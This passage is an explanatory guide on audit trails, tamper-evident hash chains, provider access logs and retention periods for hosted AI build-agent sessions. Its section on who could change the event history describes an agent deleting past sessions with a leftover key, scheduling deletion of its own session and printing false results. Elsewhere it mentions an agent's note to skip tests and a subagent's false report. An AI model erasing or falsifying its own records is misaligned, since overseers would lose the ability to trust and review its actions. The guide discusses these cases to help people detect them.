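In this invented example, the firm runs its build agent in a self-hosted sandbox and has enabled all of these records. At 01:12:05 the agent runs `bash scripts/prepare.sh`. Twenty-six seconds later the tool returns "Dependencies ready." and the agent moves on to the tests.

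The script contacted three hosts. It downloaded a library from the package registry, sent build statistics to a service the firm uses, and uploaded a compressed copy of the `config` folder to a file-sharing host nobody at the firm recognises. It then deleted the compressed copy.

| Record | What the engineer finds |
|---|---|
| Event history | The command and "Dependencies ready." |
| OpenTelemetry trace, metadata only | One tool call that took 26 seconds and reported no error |
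| Process log | The script started a package manager, a program that sent the statistics, `tar` on the `config` folder, `curl` with an upload address, and `rm` |
| Network log | 14 MB received from the registry, 2 KB sent to the statistics service, and 3.1 MB sent to the file-sharing host |
| File snapshots | A new library, an unchanged `config` folder, and no compressed file |
| Registry's log | The exact version of the library |
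| Statistics service's log | A normal build report |

Nothing in the event history or the trace looks suspicious, but the network log shows the unfamiliar host, and the process log links it to the `config` folder. The engineer can check whether the script uploaded the whole folder by compressing the copy from the earlier snapshot in the same way. If the result is also about 3.1 MB, it very probably did. She can't compare the contents, because the connection was encrypted and the script deleted the compressed file, so she should revoke every key in the folder.

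She still needs to know who put the upload in the script. If an earlier tool call in the event history added those lines, the agent wrote them, and she can look at what it had read just before. If git shows that a colleague's account added them in August, the agent may have run the script without opening it. In that case, its reasoning wouldn't mention the upload, even if it faithfully reflected the agent's decisions.

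In a provider-hosted sandbox, the engineer would have the event history, the trace, the two outside services' logs and the script in git. She could read what the script was supposed to do but might not learn whether the upload succeeded. If the firm had limited the network to approved hosts, the proxy should have blocked the upload. But a script that ignores failed uploads would have printed "Dependencies ready." either way, so the event history would look the same.

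## Protecting the record and controlling who can read it

The engineer who traced the upload to an unfamiliar file-sharing host trusted every record she opened, but someone with a reason to hide the upload could have altered or deleted records before she looked. For the event history, she would have to check separately whether the agent, her own company or the provider could have done this, because a safeguard against one may not stop the others.

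### Who could change the event history

The agent has the least opportunity to tamper with the log, because Anthropic keeps it outside the sandbox. But if the customer leaves an API key for the platform inside the sandbox, the agent could probably use it to delete earlier sessions. The platform doesn't allow running sessions to be deleted, but the agent could probably leave behind a script that deletes its own session once the session is idle. The agent also produces much of what goes into the log, so it can add false information without editing the log, by running a command that prints a false result.

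Anthropic's documented interface for the hosted platform has no call that lets a customer change or remove a single event, according to *Audit Log Integrity (Claude Managed Agent)* by LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems. LatticeFlow AI gave the platform full marks for immutability, but it checked only the documentation, not a live session. It also warns that a customer can erase a session's whole history. These findings don't apply to the self-hosted platform, where the customer runs the database.

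Keeping the log outside the sandbox doesn't restrict the provider, which runs the database and decides what its interface returns. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic stopped returning file names in its Activity Feed, a separate record of activity in a customer's account, and the names also disappeared from entries recorded before the change. That change was harmless, and Anthropic announced it in its release notes. But a provider could make a similar change to a session's history without announcing it, and a customer without its own copy would have nothing to compare the history with.

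### How an append-only log can disappear

An append-only design doesn't stop someone from deleting the whole log. When a customer deletes a session, Anthropic permanently removes its events, sandbox and any files the session produced. Archiving a session instead keeps its history and only stops new events. OpenAI warns that physical cleanup may continue after a deleted session disappears from the interface. According to Microsoft's *Delete a session*, Foundry returns the same reply whether it deleted the session or the session never existed, so the reply can't confirm that the session existed.

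Customers have good reasons to delete sessions, such as removing personal data that an agent printed by mistake. But the same permission lets someone remove sessions selectively. If an auditor is examining thirty nightly builds, deleting the one session that published a package would mislead her much as deleting one event from a log would.

The Activity Feed records the deletion of agent sessions, as well as their creation, updating and archiving, according to Anthropic's *Query compliance activities*. A reviewer could therefore learn that a deleted session existed and which account or key deleted it, but not what it contained. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* gives the retention period for these entries as six years, starting when the customer first enables the Compliance API, which provides the feed.

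An admin may be able to interrupt this trail. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, an admin of a standalone Console organisation (a developer account that isn't part of a Claude Enterprise contract) can turn the Compliance API off. Activity while it is off can't be recovered, but the feed records who changed the setting and when. For example, an admin could turn it off at 9:00, delete a session and turn it back on at 9:05, leaving no record of the deletion. A reviewer who noticed the gap could look for sessions that have a creation entry but no longer exist.

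The firm should check whether the key its monitoring program uses to start sessions can also delete them. When each session ends, the firm should copy its events to storage that the people who run the agent can't change.

### Making changes detectable

A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes to a log, even by the log's operator. It relies on hashes, the short codes that also reveal changed files in a snapshot. With a good hash function, H, finding a different text with the same code is practically impossible. Each event in the chain gets a code computed from its own text and the code before it:

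h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the text of event i, h(i) is its code, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose a session has four events, and after a dispute somebody changes the second to make it look as if the customer allowed publishing. The codes below are invented and shorter than real ones, which have 64 characters when produced by SHA-256, a common hash function.

| Event | Original text | Original code | Code after the change to event 2 |
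|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer: "Make the tests pass." | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Customer: "Don't publish anything." (changed to "Publish when the tests pass.") | 42b9 | d05f |
| 3 | Agent: starts the "verify" pipeline | e817 | 19aa |
| 4 | Tool result: "Published date-utils 2.3.2." | 5d3c | b6e2 |

Events 3 and 4 have the same text in both versions, but their codes differ because each event's code depends on the code of the event before it. If the forger changes only the text of event 2, anyone who recomputes the chain will find that event 2's stored code is wrong.

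A forger who controls the whole log can also recompute every later code to produce a valid chain. Someone the forger doesn't control can expose the forgery by keeping a copy of the latest code, 5d3c. The same copy reveals a shortened log. If the forger removes event 4, the remaining three events still form a valid chain, but it ends in e817 instead of 5d3c. If the firm sends the latest code to its client every ten minutes, a forger can rewrite undetected only the events since the last code the client received.

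A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the harness never recorded. If the agent deleted a file and the harness wrote no entry for it, all the codes would still be correct. They would also be correct if an entry was false when the harness wrote it.

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) linked each document's timestamp to earlier ones so that even the timestamping service couldn't backdate a document. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a logger for machines that an attacker might take over. The logger changes its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an attacker who breaks in can't change earlier entries without detection, but can still falsify later ones. This design would suit a process logger in a self-hosted sandbox, where a hijacked agent might eventually gain control of the machine.

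Checking one event in a long hash chain requires a lot of data, so Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a tree. Their log can produce an inclusion proof, which shows that a particular event is in the log, and a consistency proof, which shows that a later version of the log contains an earlier one unchanged. To prove that one event was in a log of 80 million, their tree needed 3 kilobytes of data, while they estimated that an ordinary chain might need 800 megabytes.

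Recent proposals apply these methods to AI systems. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes cryptographic attestations of an agent's actions while it runs, and small auditing agents that compare what it does with what it was meant to do. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident record that links technical events with approvals and waivers. This could help with anonymous approvals, since it ties a change to whoever authorised it. However, if an attacker approved something with a stolen account, the record would show the account's owner as the approver.

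In late November 2026, Anthropic documented inclusion and consistency proofs for its log of staff access to customer content. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a signed, append-only beta log that customers can check on their own computers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to document such proofs for a session's event history.

A firm using the platform can partly make up for this by having a program save each event as it arrives, add it to a hash chain, and send the latest hash to an outside party, such as the firm's client or a timestamping service. If the provider's history later differs from the saved copy, the firm can show that its own copy hasn't changed since it sent the hash. This doesn't prove that the provider's original entry was accurate or that the firm saved exactly what it received, because the firm could have altered an event before hashing it.

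To avoid false alarms, the program should wait until a queued message has a processing time before hashing it. It should also keep the original response, since a later version of the provider's interface might return the same event's fields in a different order.

### Customer staff and compliance tools

Anthropic requires the Developer or Admin role to use the session viewer. Either role might let an auditor change the agents she is auditing, so the firm should check the role's permissions before giving it to her. Giving her exported copies instead avoids this problem, but she then depends on whoever exports them.

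The firm may not be able to find out which employees read an agent session. Anthropic's list of recorded activities includes viewing a chat in its Claude apps, but apparently not viewing an agent session. Anthropic also warns that a "viewed" entry for a chat means only that an app loaded the content, sometimes in the background.

The data available through Anthropic's Compliance API depends on the customer's contract. According to the *Compliance API* documentation, a standalone Console organisation can query only the Activity Feed, which covers sign-ins, settings changes, and the creation or deletion of resources, but not prompts or model responses. Claude Enterprise customers can also retrieve chats, files and transcripts from Anthropic's apps.

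The difference dates from March 2026, when Anthropic brought the API to its developer platform. The API excluded users' interactions with the model there, according to *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*, the Italian page of the announcement. Anthropic has since expanded what Enterprise customers can retrieve, starting with transcripts from its office-work and coding agents, as described in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*.

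The Compliance API doesn't return Managed Agents transcripts, even under an Enterprise contract, because its content comes from Enterprise products and Managed Agents runs on the developer platform. The firm therefore has to fetch its build agent's events through the ordinary sessions interface. Enterprise transcripts omit reasoning and by default cut each tool input or text result to 10,000 bytes, which a long test log could easily exceed. Customers can request up to about one megabyte for each.

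The feed is also imperfect evidence of who did something. An entry can name a user when the action came from a process that Anthropic ran on that user's behalf, such as a migration of memory stores. An investigator who finds a deleted memory note should therefore ask Anthropic about migrations before accusing a colleague.

Connecting a compliance tool adds another company to those that can read the record. Help Net Security's *Security tools can now scan Claude Enterprise chats and uploads for sensitive data* reports that more than 100 vendors have integrations. Some archive whole conversations for financial firms, while others, such as Salt Security, read no conversation content. Customers should give each tool its own key with the narrowest permissions that work. Reading and deleting user content are separate permissions, so an archiving tool doesn't need delete access.

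Separate keys also make it easier to trace who read the record. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, the feed records each use of the Compliance API with the key's identifier. If three auditors share a key, the entry doesn't show which of them used it.

### The provider's own staff

Anthropic promises Access Transparency customers a log entry each time one of its employees views covered content. The entry gives the time, the employee's department, a reason code and the message's identifier, but not the employee's name. It can take up to two business days to appear. Customers who don't save message identifiers with their own records may not be able to tell which conversation the employee read.

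Access Transparency appears not to cover hosted Managed Agents sessions, because it excludes anything that zero data retention doesn't cover, and zero data retention doesn't cover those sessions. A customer with an empty access feed therefore can't conclude that nobody at Anthropic read its agent's transcripts. Access Transparency probably does cover model requests that a customer sends from the self-hosted platform to Anthropic's own interface.

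Even for covered content, the feed records only human access, so automated safety systems can process prompts without creating access entries. Anthropic's internal tools have to emit an entry for every view, and if a tool failed to do so, the log would still pass all the proof checks. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, adds that somebody has to examine the entries themselves, because a valid proof doesn't mean that the recorded action was acceptable.

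Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it promises customers who previously had zero data retention that no staff can read their retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them when, for example, an automated system flags the content, but the reviewers can't suppress the log of their access. Customers can't assume that this promise covers hosted agent sessions, and should ask for the access rules in writing.

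Google Cloud offers a similar service, Access Transparency. Its guide, *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, describes entries that list the affected resource, the action, the time and the reason, such as a support case number. A reviewer could compare that case number with the firm's own support requests, which is harder with a general code like `safety_review`. Customers of Google's hosted agents would need to check whether the service covers their sessions.

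| Reader | What they can read of a hosted Anthropic session | Record of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and Admins | The session viewer and downloaded events | Apparently none in the Activity Feed |
| Compliance API tools | That someone created, changed or deleted the session, but not its content | The key's identifier |
| Anthropic's staff | Content, for the purposes the contract and usage policies allow | Apparently outside Access Transparency |
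| Outside auditors | Whatever the holder of the record provides | Depends on the method of access |

### Encryption keys that the customer holds

A customer that holds its own encryption key can stop the provider from reading stored data. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes how a customer creates a key in Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud and lets Anthropic use it. Within about an hour of the customer disabling the key, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the protected data. The key protects only data written after it takes effect, and the customer can't later remove or replace it. Anthropic uses the key to encrypt "certain data", which varies by product, so the customer should confirm whether this includes agent sessions.

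These keys don't protect the record from alteration. Anthropic must be able to use the key while the service runs, so it could read an entry, change it and encrypt the new version. The cloud's log of key use can also miss some reads, because Anthropic keeps keys in memory for short periods and can read several messages without requesting the key again. In rare cases, such as an investigation of severe harm, Anthropic preserves content without the protection of the customer's key and notifies the customer through the feed.

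A customer-held key adds another way to destroy a record. If an employee deletes the key, every transcript it protects becomes unreadable, including those the employee had no permission to delete. OpenAI offers a comparable arrangement and says the master key always stays outside its systems. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* warns that nobody can recover the data once the key is lost. People whose agents are under review should therefore not administer these keys, and the firm should require two people to approve any key deletion. Amazon waits at least seven days before destroying a key, which gives a colleague time to object.

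### How much outside auditors should see

Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) made an early case for wider access in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways for governments, companies and the public to learn where agents operate and what they do. They recognised that more informative measures are more intrusive, and that collecting this information could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

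The argument for access is strongest when the holder of the record has something to lose. If the build agent published a faulty package, the firm and the provider might each prefer an account in which the other was responsible. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that public reports omit the sensitive details investigators need, and recommend that developers and deployers keep information such as activity logs and provide it to investigators on request.

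Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits of leading AI companies require deep, secure access to information the companies don't publish. The highest of their four levels of assurance is meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. An auditor who reads only what the company selected couldn't provide that level of assurance.

Letting an auditor read the build agent's log raises a privacy objection because the log may contain a client's source code, an employee's messages and customers' addresses from a test database. None of these people agreed to this, and every copy the auditor takes gives an attacker another place to steal their data from. An audit could also expose trade secrets in the customer's code and the provider's harness.

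Rules that require detailed logs could also strengthen the large providers. They already store the records, so compliance would cost them less than a company running its own agents, and each new customer would add to what they know about other businesses. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that agents controlled by dominant platforms would deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave, and they favour agents that users control. Letting customers hold the records fits that aim better, but outsiders then need a way to detect whether a customer has tampered with them.

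Inclusion proofs can reduce this conflict. If the customer gives the auditor a signed hash of the whole log at the start, it can later show her one event and prove it was in the log without revealing the rest. For a log of a million events, the proof needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The customer should add a random value to each event before hashing it. Otherwise, the auditor could guess a short hidden entry, such as "allow", and check her guess against the hash.

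These proofs don't stop the customer from showing only favourable events, so the auditor should choose which sessions to examine from a list the customer fixed in advance. If 5 percent of a firm's sessions contain an unauthorised action that she would recognise, reading 60 sessions chosen at random gives her about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such action. If only one session in a thousand contains one, she would need to read about 3,000 sessions for the same chance. Selective access can therefore work for a dispute about a known night or for a common problem, but a search for rare misconduct requires access to far more of the record.

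## Deciding how long to keep session records

The firm's build agent produces a new event history every night, and Anthropic keeps hosted transcripts until the customer deletes them. The firm therefore has to choose a retention period, meaning how long it keeps a record before deleting it, and carry out the deletions itself. If the period is short, the firm could delete evidence before anyone knows there was an incident, but keeping records longer means holding more personal data that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

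### What one session leaves behind

The first step is to list the records, because one night's repair leaves them in several places. Deleting the session removes its event history, sandbox and output files, but not files that an engineer uploaded separately. Anthropic also leaves memory stores in place, so if the agent copied a customer's address into its notes during the session, the address would remain there after the session was deleted.

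According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, as of June 2026, each change to a memory creates a version that remains after the memory is deleted. Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days but always keeps the recent ones. A reviewer tracing a bad note to a session two months earlier could therefore find that the version she needs is gone. A note that rarely changes, however, might keep its whole history.

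If the firm exports traces, the monitoring company holds them under its own retention rules, and Anthropic's Activity Feed keeps separate entries about the session. If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a session, Anthropic can also keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. For Claude's Slack app, Slack's *Claude* says that scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers can be kept for seven years.

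Deleting the original data also doesn't delete the agent's copy. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* describes this for Claude Tag, an agent that works inside Slack. If someone deletes a message that Claude has read, the message stays in Claude's transcript, and if someone edits it, the transcript keeps both versions. Switching Claude Tag off or letting the plan lapse deletes nothing. Similarly, if the build agent prints a row from a test database, removing the row later leaves the printed copy in the event history.

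The table lists documented retention periods. The 2025 entries are the oldest, so customers should recheck them first. "Confirm" again marks a point that customers need to settle with the provider.

| Provider | Record | Period | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hosted event history, sandbox and session outputs | Until the customer deletes the session | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Uploaded files | Until deletion, or an expiry date the customer sets | November 2026 |
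| Anthropic | Past versions of memories | 30 days; recent versions longer | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Prompts and responses of its most capable models | 30 days | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Flagged inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Activity Feed | 6 years | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, self-hosted platform | Event history in the customer's database | Until the customer deletes it | November 2026 |
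| OpenAI | Agents API sessions | Customer can delete them; confirm whether they also expire | 2026 |
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days by default | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Stored responses in the Responses API | 30 days by default | 2025 |
| Amazon | AgentCore sandbox | Ends after 15 idle minutes or 8 hours by default | 2025 |
| Amazon | AgentCore short-term memory | Customer sets it, up to 365 days | 2025 |
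| Amazon | CloudWatch logs | No expiry by default | 2025 |
| Amazon | CloudTrail event history | 90 days | 2025 |
| Google | Managed Agents API sessions | Confirm | |
| Google | Cloud Logging, default storage | 30 days | 2025 |
| Google | Logs of administrative changes | 400 days | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Foundry agent sessions | Confirm | |
| Microsoft | Application Insights traces | 90 days by default | 2025 |
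| Microsoft | Azure activity log | 90 days | 2025 |

Several of these defaults would surprise an investigator. On Amazon, the sandbox from an overnight run could be gone by the next morning, while a log of everything the agent printed could stay in CloudWatch for years. On Google's cloud, an auditor who arrives after two months could still learn who reconfigured the agent, but the agent's own log entries would have expired unless someone had extended the default retention period.

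A retention setting for one product may not apply to another. Owners of a Claude Enterprise plan can set a custom retention period of 30 days or more, but Anthropic does not apply it to Managed Agents. An administrator who sets 30 days for the Enterprise plan could wrongly assume that the build agent's transcripts also expire after 30 days.

### Why zero data retention excludes hosted agents

Under a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic doesn't store prompts and responses after it returns the answer. Hosted sessions are excluded from these agreements because the harness needs the earlier events to continue after a pause or crash. Sessions that use self-hosted sandboxes are excluded too, since Anthropic still keeps their event history.

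Anthropic gives the same reason for excluding Managed Agents from its HIPAA agreements, but that reason explains this exclusion less well. HIPAA allows a company to store health data if it protects the data properly, and Anthropic says its own HIPAA arrangement permits storage with encryption, access controls and audit logs. The product's beta status may matter more, because Anthropic generally leaves beta features out of these agreements.

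Anthropic's interface usually rejects a request that uses an excluded feature if it comes from an organisation set up for HIPAA. It does not do this for an organisation with zero data retention, so a developer there could start a hosted agent session, and Anthropic would store the transcript until somebody deleted it. A company that has promised its clients zero retention should therefore check regularly whether its account contains any agent sessions.

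Other coding agents also handle model requests and session records separately. In *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, a coding-tool company, a customer asked how to delete the records of its cloud agents. Cursor replied that its zero-retention agreements with model providers didn't cover transcripts and machine snapshots, which it stored itself. Customers could archive sessions but couldn't delete them or set a retention period. With Anthropic's related coding product, a customer can run sessions on its own machines and send model requests to Amazon or Google, but the session content still goes to Anthropic.

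The self-hosted platform is the exception, because the customer stores the event history. Anthropic applies a customer's zero data retention agreement to the platform's model requests as it does to any other requests.

Some data can still remain outside the customer's network. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so they are unavailable under zero data retention unless Anthropic specifically authorises it. Anthropic introduced the requirement in June 2026 to detect misuse spread over many requests, such as hundreds of slightly different versions of one forbidden prompt. A customer can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace (a separate area of its account) and keep zero retention in the others. If requests go through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with that cloud provider.

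Requests sent directly to Anthropic from the self-hosted platform also carry identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment. Vonk reports that customers can't turn these off and that each one encodes the time the customer's server created it. The identifiers contain no names or content, but they would let Anthropic group requests by session. A customer with strict confidentiality duties should ask how long Anthropic keeps these identifiers.

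The 30-day copy isn't a backup for the customer, so if the firm deletes its only transcript on day 10, it should assume the evidence is gone.

### Evidence and personal data

The Cursor customer wanted to delete everything after two weeks or a month. It said short retention would let it give its agents access to more company data, possibly including customers' data. This is a strong argument for deletion, because anyone who stole the records would get at most a month of what the agents had read instead of everything they had ever read.

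A company that keeps session records for less time holds less personal data. Suppose it runs ten sessions a day and one in fifty prints personal data. If it keeps records for 30 days, it holds 300 sessions at any time, about six of which contain personal data. If it keeps them for six months, it holds about 1,830 sessions, about 37 of which contain personal data. If it never deletes anything, after three years it holds 10,950 sessions, about 219 of which contain personal data.

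But if a faulty release destroys a user's files, the user may need the event history as proof, and the firm may need it to show that it told the agent not to publish. Neither can know on the night of the session which records they will need.

How much long retention conflicts with privacy depends on what the record contains. An investigator often needs to know that the agent queried the customer table at 02:14 and received 40 rows, but may not need the rows themselves. Keeping a record of the query and row count for a year does little harm to the customers. Filtering out personal data when the agent reads it is better still, because the data then never enters the event history.

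### The six-month minimum in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping records from high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use.

Article 19 requires the system's provider, as the Act defines it, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. Each duty covers only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

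Neither duty applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A recruitment agency that ranks applicants with a hosted agent would be a deployer and might also be the provider. The transcripts would be on Anthropic's servers, but the agency can export and delete them, so it should assume they are under its control. A cleanup job that deletes them after 30 days could break the law unless the agency has already copied the required events elsewhere.

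Article 12 lists the fields a log must contain only for certain biometric systems, so it doesn't clearly require the full text of every tool result. But a bare list of the recruitment agent's tool calls might not reveal that the agent marked applicants down for career breaks. The agency would be safer keeping enough content to explain each ranking, and keeping it for the full six months.

### Storage limits and erasure under the GDPR

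By contrast, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The law gives no number of days, so the firm has to state a purpose and justify the period. "We might need it someday" would be a weak justification. A stronger one would be specific enough to check, such as "we investigate failed releases, and our clients usually report them within ten weeks."

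Under Article 17, people can ask an organisation to erase their data, and the organisation normally has one month to respond. It can refuse to the extent that it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. Article 18 lets people ask an organisation to keep data that it no longer needs but that they need for a legal claim. The user with the destroyed files could use this right to stop the firm from deleting the log on schedule.

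Customers can't remove a single event from a session on Anthropic's hosted platform. If a client asks the firm to erase her address, and it appears in one tool result among 3,000 events, the firm has to delete the whole session. If it still needs the rest, it should first export the history, remove the address from the copy and note what it removed and why. A firm that hashes its events should store the text separately from the hashes so that it can erase text without breaking the hash chain.

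The address could also be in an uploaded file, a trace, a downloaded copy or the agent's memory. Memory is easier to correct because Anthropic lets customers redact an old version while keeping the record of who changed it and when. The current version can't be redacted, so the firm must first write a corrected one or delete the memory. Dreaming creates a new memory store and leaves the original unchanged, so a firm that uses it should search both.

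Even then, deleted Claude Tag data can stay in routine backups for a limited period, and other providers have similar delays. The firm's reply to the client should mention backups and any safety copy the provider may hold.

### A longer rule for securities firms

Some industries have much longer minimums. US Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep business communications for at least three years and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. If a broker-dealer's AI agent messages clients, the firm must keep those messages even if it deletes the rest of the session.

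The rule also limits how a broker can store its records. Since 2023, it has been able to use either storage that prevents any change or a system that can recreate the original if someone changes or deletes it. Anthropic's hosted event history alone would presumably not meet this requirement, because deleting a session permanently removes its events. The broker would need to send copies to a suitable archive as the agent works.

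It is harder to judge whether the rule covers the agent's internal tool calls, and the answer may depend on what they contain. A broker should settle this with its lawyers before setting up automatic deletion.

### When a court stops deletion

A court can override a provider's retention policy, even for customers who are not involved in the lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI over copyright, and on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. At the time, OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days.

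The order affected most ChatGPT users and API customers without zero data retention. OpenAI said ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu customers were not affected. It argued that the order undermined its users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its challenge in June.

In October 2025, Wang ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs, effective 26 September. OpenAI returned to its usual deletion schedule but still had to keep the data it had already preserved. In November, Wang ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

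OpenAI launched the Agents API after these orders, but a similar order could cover it. Customers can't use zero data retention there to avoid such an order. A customer that promises its own clients deletion within 30 days should therefore add an exception for legal requirements.

The firm itself can also have to preserve records. In US federal litigation, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic evidence. If the firm's nightly cleanup deletes the disputed session after a client threatens to sue, the court can order measures to make up for the loss. The penalties are heaviest if the firm intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

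### How late an incident can surface

A retention period is useful only if it is longer than the delay before someone asks for the record. In the 2026 incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The table applies three retention periods to a record created on 18 June. It doesn't describe what OpenAI or the Australian government kept.

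| Retention period | Deletion date | When OpenAI learned of it in August | When the government learned of it on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18 July | Gone for at least two weeks | Gone for 54 days |
| 90 days | 16 September | 16 to 46 days left | 6 days left |
| Six months | 18 December | 109 to 139 days left | 99 days left |

With a 30-day retention period, the record would have been deleted before OpenAI knew there was anything to look for. A 90-day period would have left the government six days to find the right system, identify the record and stop its deletion. A long weekend or a slow reply from a supplier could have used up most of that time.

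The table also understates the loss, because investigators need to see what happened before the access. On 10 September, a 90-day policy would have left records going back only to 12 June, six days before the access, while a six-month policy would have left records going back to 10 March. If the access was caused by a note that an agent had saved in April, only the six-month policy would have preserved the session in which the agent saved it.

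A customer can estimate its own minimum by adding up four lengths of time:

R = d + n + h + b

Here d is the time from the incident until someone discovers it, n is the time from then until the organisation holding the records hears about it, h is the time that organisation needs to stop deletion, and b is how far back before the incident the investigation has to look. In the Medicare case, d and n together were 84 days. With a week to stop deletion and 60 days of earlier history, the minimum retention period would be 151 days. Keeping records for six months would cover that with about a month to spare, while 90 days would be about two months too short.

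One incident can't establish a typical delay, and the Medicare case may have been unusually slow. The firm should record how long each of its own past incidents took to surface. If its clients usually report faulty releases within ten days, a shorter retention period may be reasonable for the build agent. For an agent that can reach medical or financial records, the firm should plan for a longer delay, since the people harmed may not notice the harm themselves.

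### A tiered schedule

These calculations support keeping records for six months or more, but deleting most of their text much sooner would better protect privacy. The firm can do both by storing the facts an investigator is most likely to need separately from the text.

Some agent vendors already keep different records for different periods. *Skydive*, an agent product's listing in Slack's app directory, lists a limit of 30 days for proxy logs that include content and up to 12 months for metadata and security logs. The vendor keeps agent transcripts for the life of the account unless the customer deletes them, so the 30-day limit doesn't cover the most revealing record. Slack's *Manus* listing gives 7 or 14 days after the last activity, depending on the plan, for data in the agent's browser sandbox, and one year for security events stored in Amazon's cloud.

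The twelve-person firm could use the following schedule for its build agent's session records. The periods are suggestions, and a stricter law or contract would override them.

| Tier | What it contains | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Full content | Event history, session files and full-text traces | 30 days after the session's last event |
| Full content of unusual sessions | The same, for sessions with a refused tool call, a new network host or an unexpected publication | Six months |
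| Security-relevant events | Times, session and configuration identifiers, tool names, permission outcomes, approvers, program names, network destinations and file hashes | 12 months |
| Legal hold | Complete copies of named sessions | Until a lawyer releases them |

The firm has to extract the security-relevant events before it deletes the full content. It should leave tool results out of the extract and mask command arguments, which can contain a password or a customer's name. The firm should test the masking on real sessions, since a rule that catches email addresses may miss a phone number.

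With the third tier, the firm could answer many questions at day 84, but not all. In the invented case where a script uploaded the `config` folder, the firm could still find the time, the programs involved and the unfamiliar host, but not what the agent had read before it ran the script. In the case of the unwanted package, the firm would still have the pipeline call and the approval, but not the subagent's false report. It would keep a session's full text for six months only if something in the session looked unusual at the time. If an agent's worst mistakes would look like ordinary work, the firm should keep the full content of all its sessions for six months, in storage that very few people can read.

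Neither Anthropic's hosted sessions nor its self-hosted platform deletes anything because of age, so the firm needs its own cleanup program. Each day, the program can list the sessions, skip those on legal hold, check that the firm's copies exist, and delete the rest. It should count the retention period from a session's last event, because an old session can resume and Anthropic's list sorts sessions by creation date. It also has to retry failed deletions, since Anthropic won't delete a running session and may refuse if a background workflow is still open. Output files can take a few seconds to appear in the file list, so the program should check that all the expected files are there before deleting a session that ended recently.

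A firm that changes platforms should check what archiving does on the new one. Anthropic's platform preserves an archived session indefinitely, but archiving makes a conversation eligible for deletion in Coder, which is software for running development environments and agents on a customer's own servers. According to Coder's *Data Retention*, the software keeps archived conversations for 30 days by default and never removes active ones. Coder's *Debug Data Retention* describes a separate period for debugging records, which can expire while the conversation remains.

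Anthropic documents no session operation that locks a session against deletion, so records under legal hold need their own storage. When a client complains or a lawyer expects a dispute, someone should immediately add the session to the cleanup program's exception list and copy its full history, files and traces to storage that the people who run the agent can't change. The copy should include the relevant memory versions, which could otherwise expire within weeks. The hold should name the person who can release it and the sessions it covers, so that one dispute doesn't stop deletion for other clients.

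## Monitoring and reviewing sessions in volume

In an earlier example, the build agent wrote "the payment tests are unreliable, skip them" into its memory in October and followed the note in November. The platform had stored the note for weeks, but nobody had read it. Storing a session's history provides oversight only if a person or a program reads it and can act on what they find.

The twelve-person firm runs one repair a night, so an engineer can read each session the next morning. A larger company might run 100,000 sessions a year. Reading them all at fifteen minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about fourteen people working full time, so the company needs to choose which sessions people read.

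### Stopping an action or finding it later

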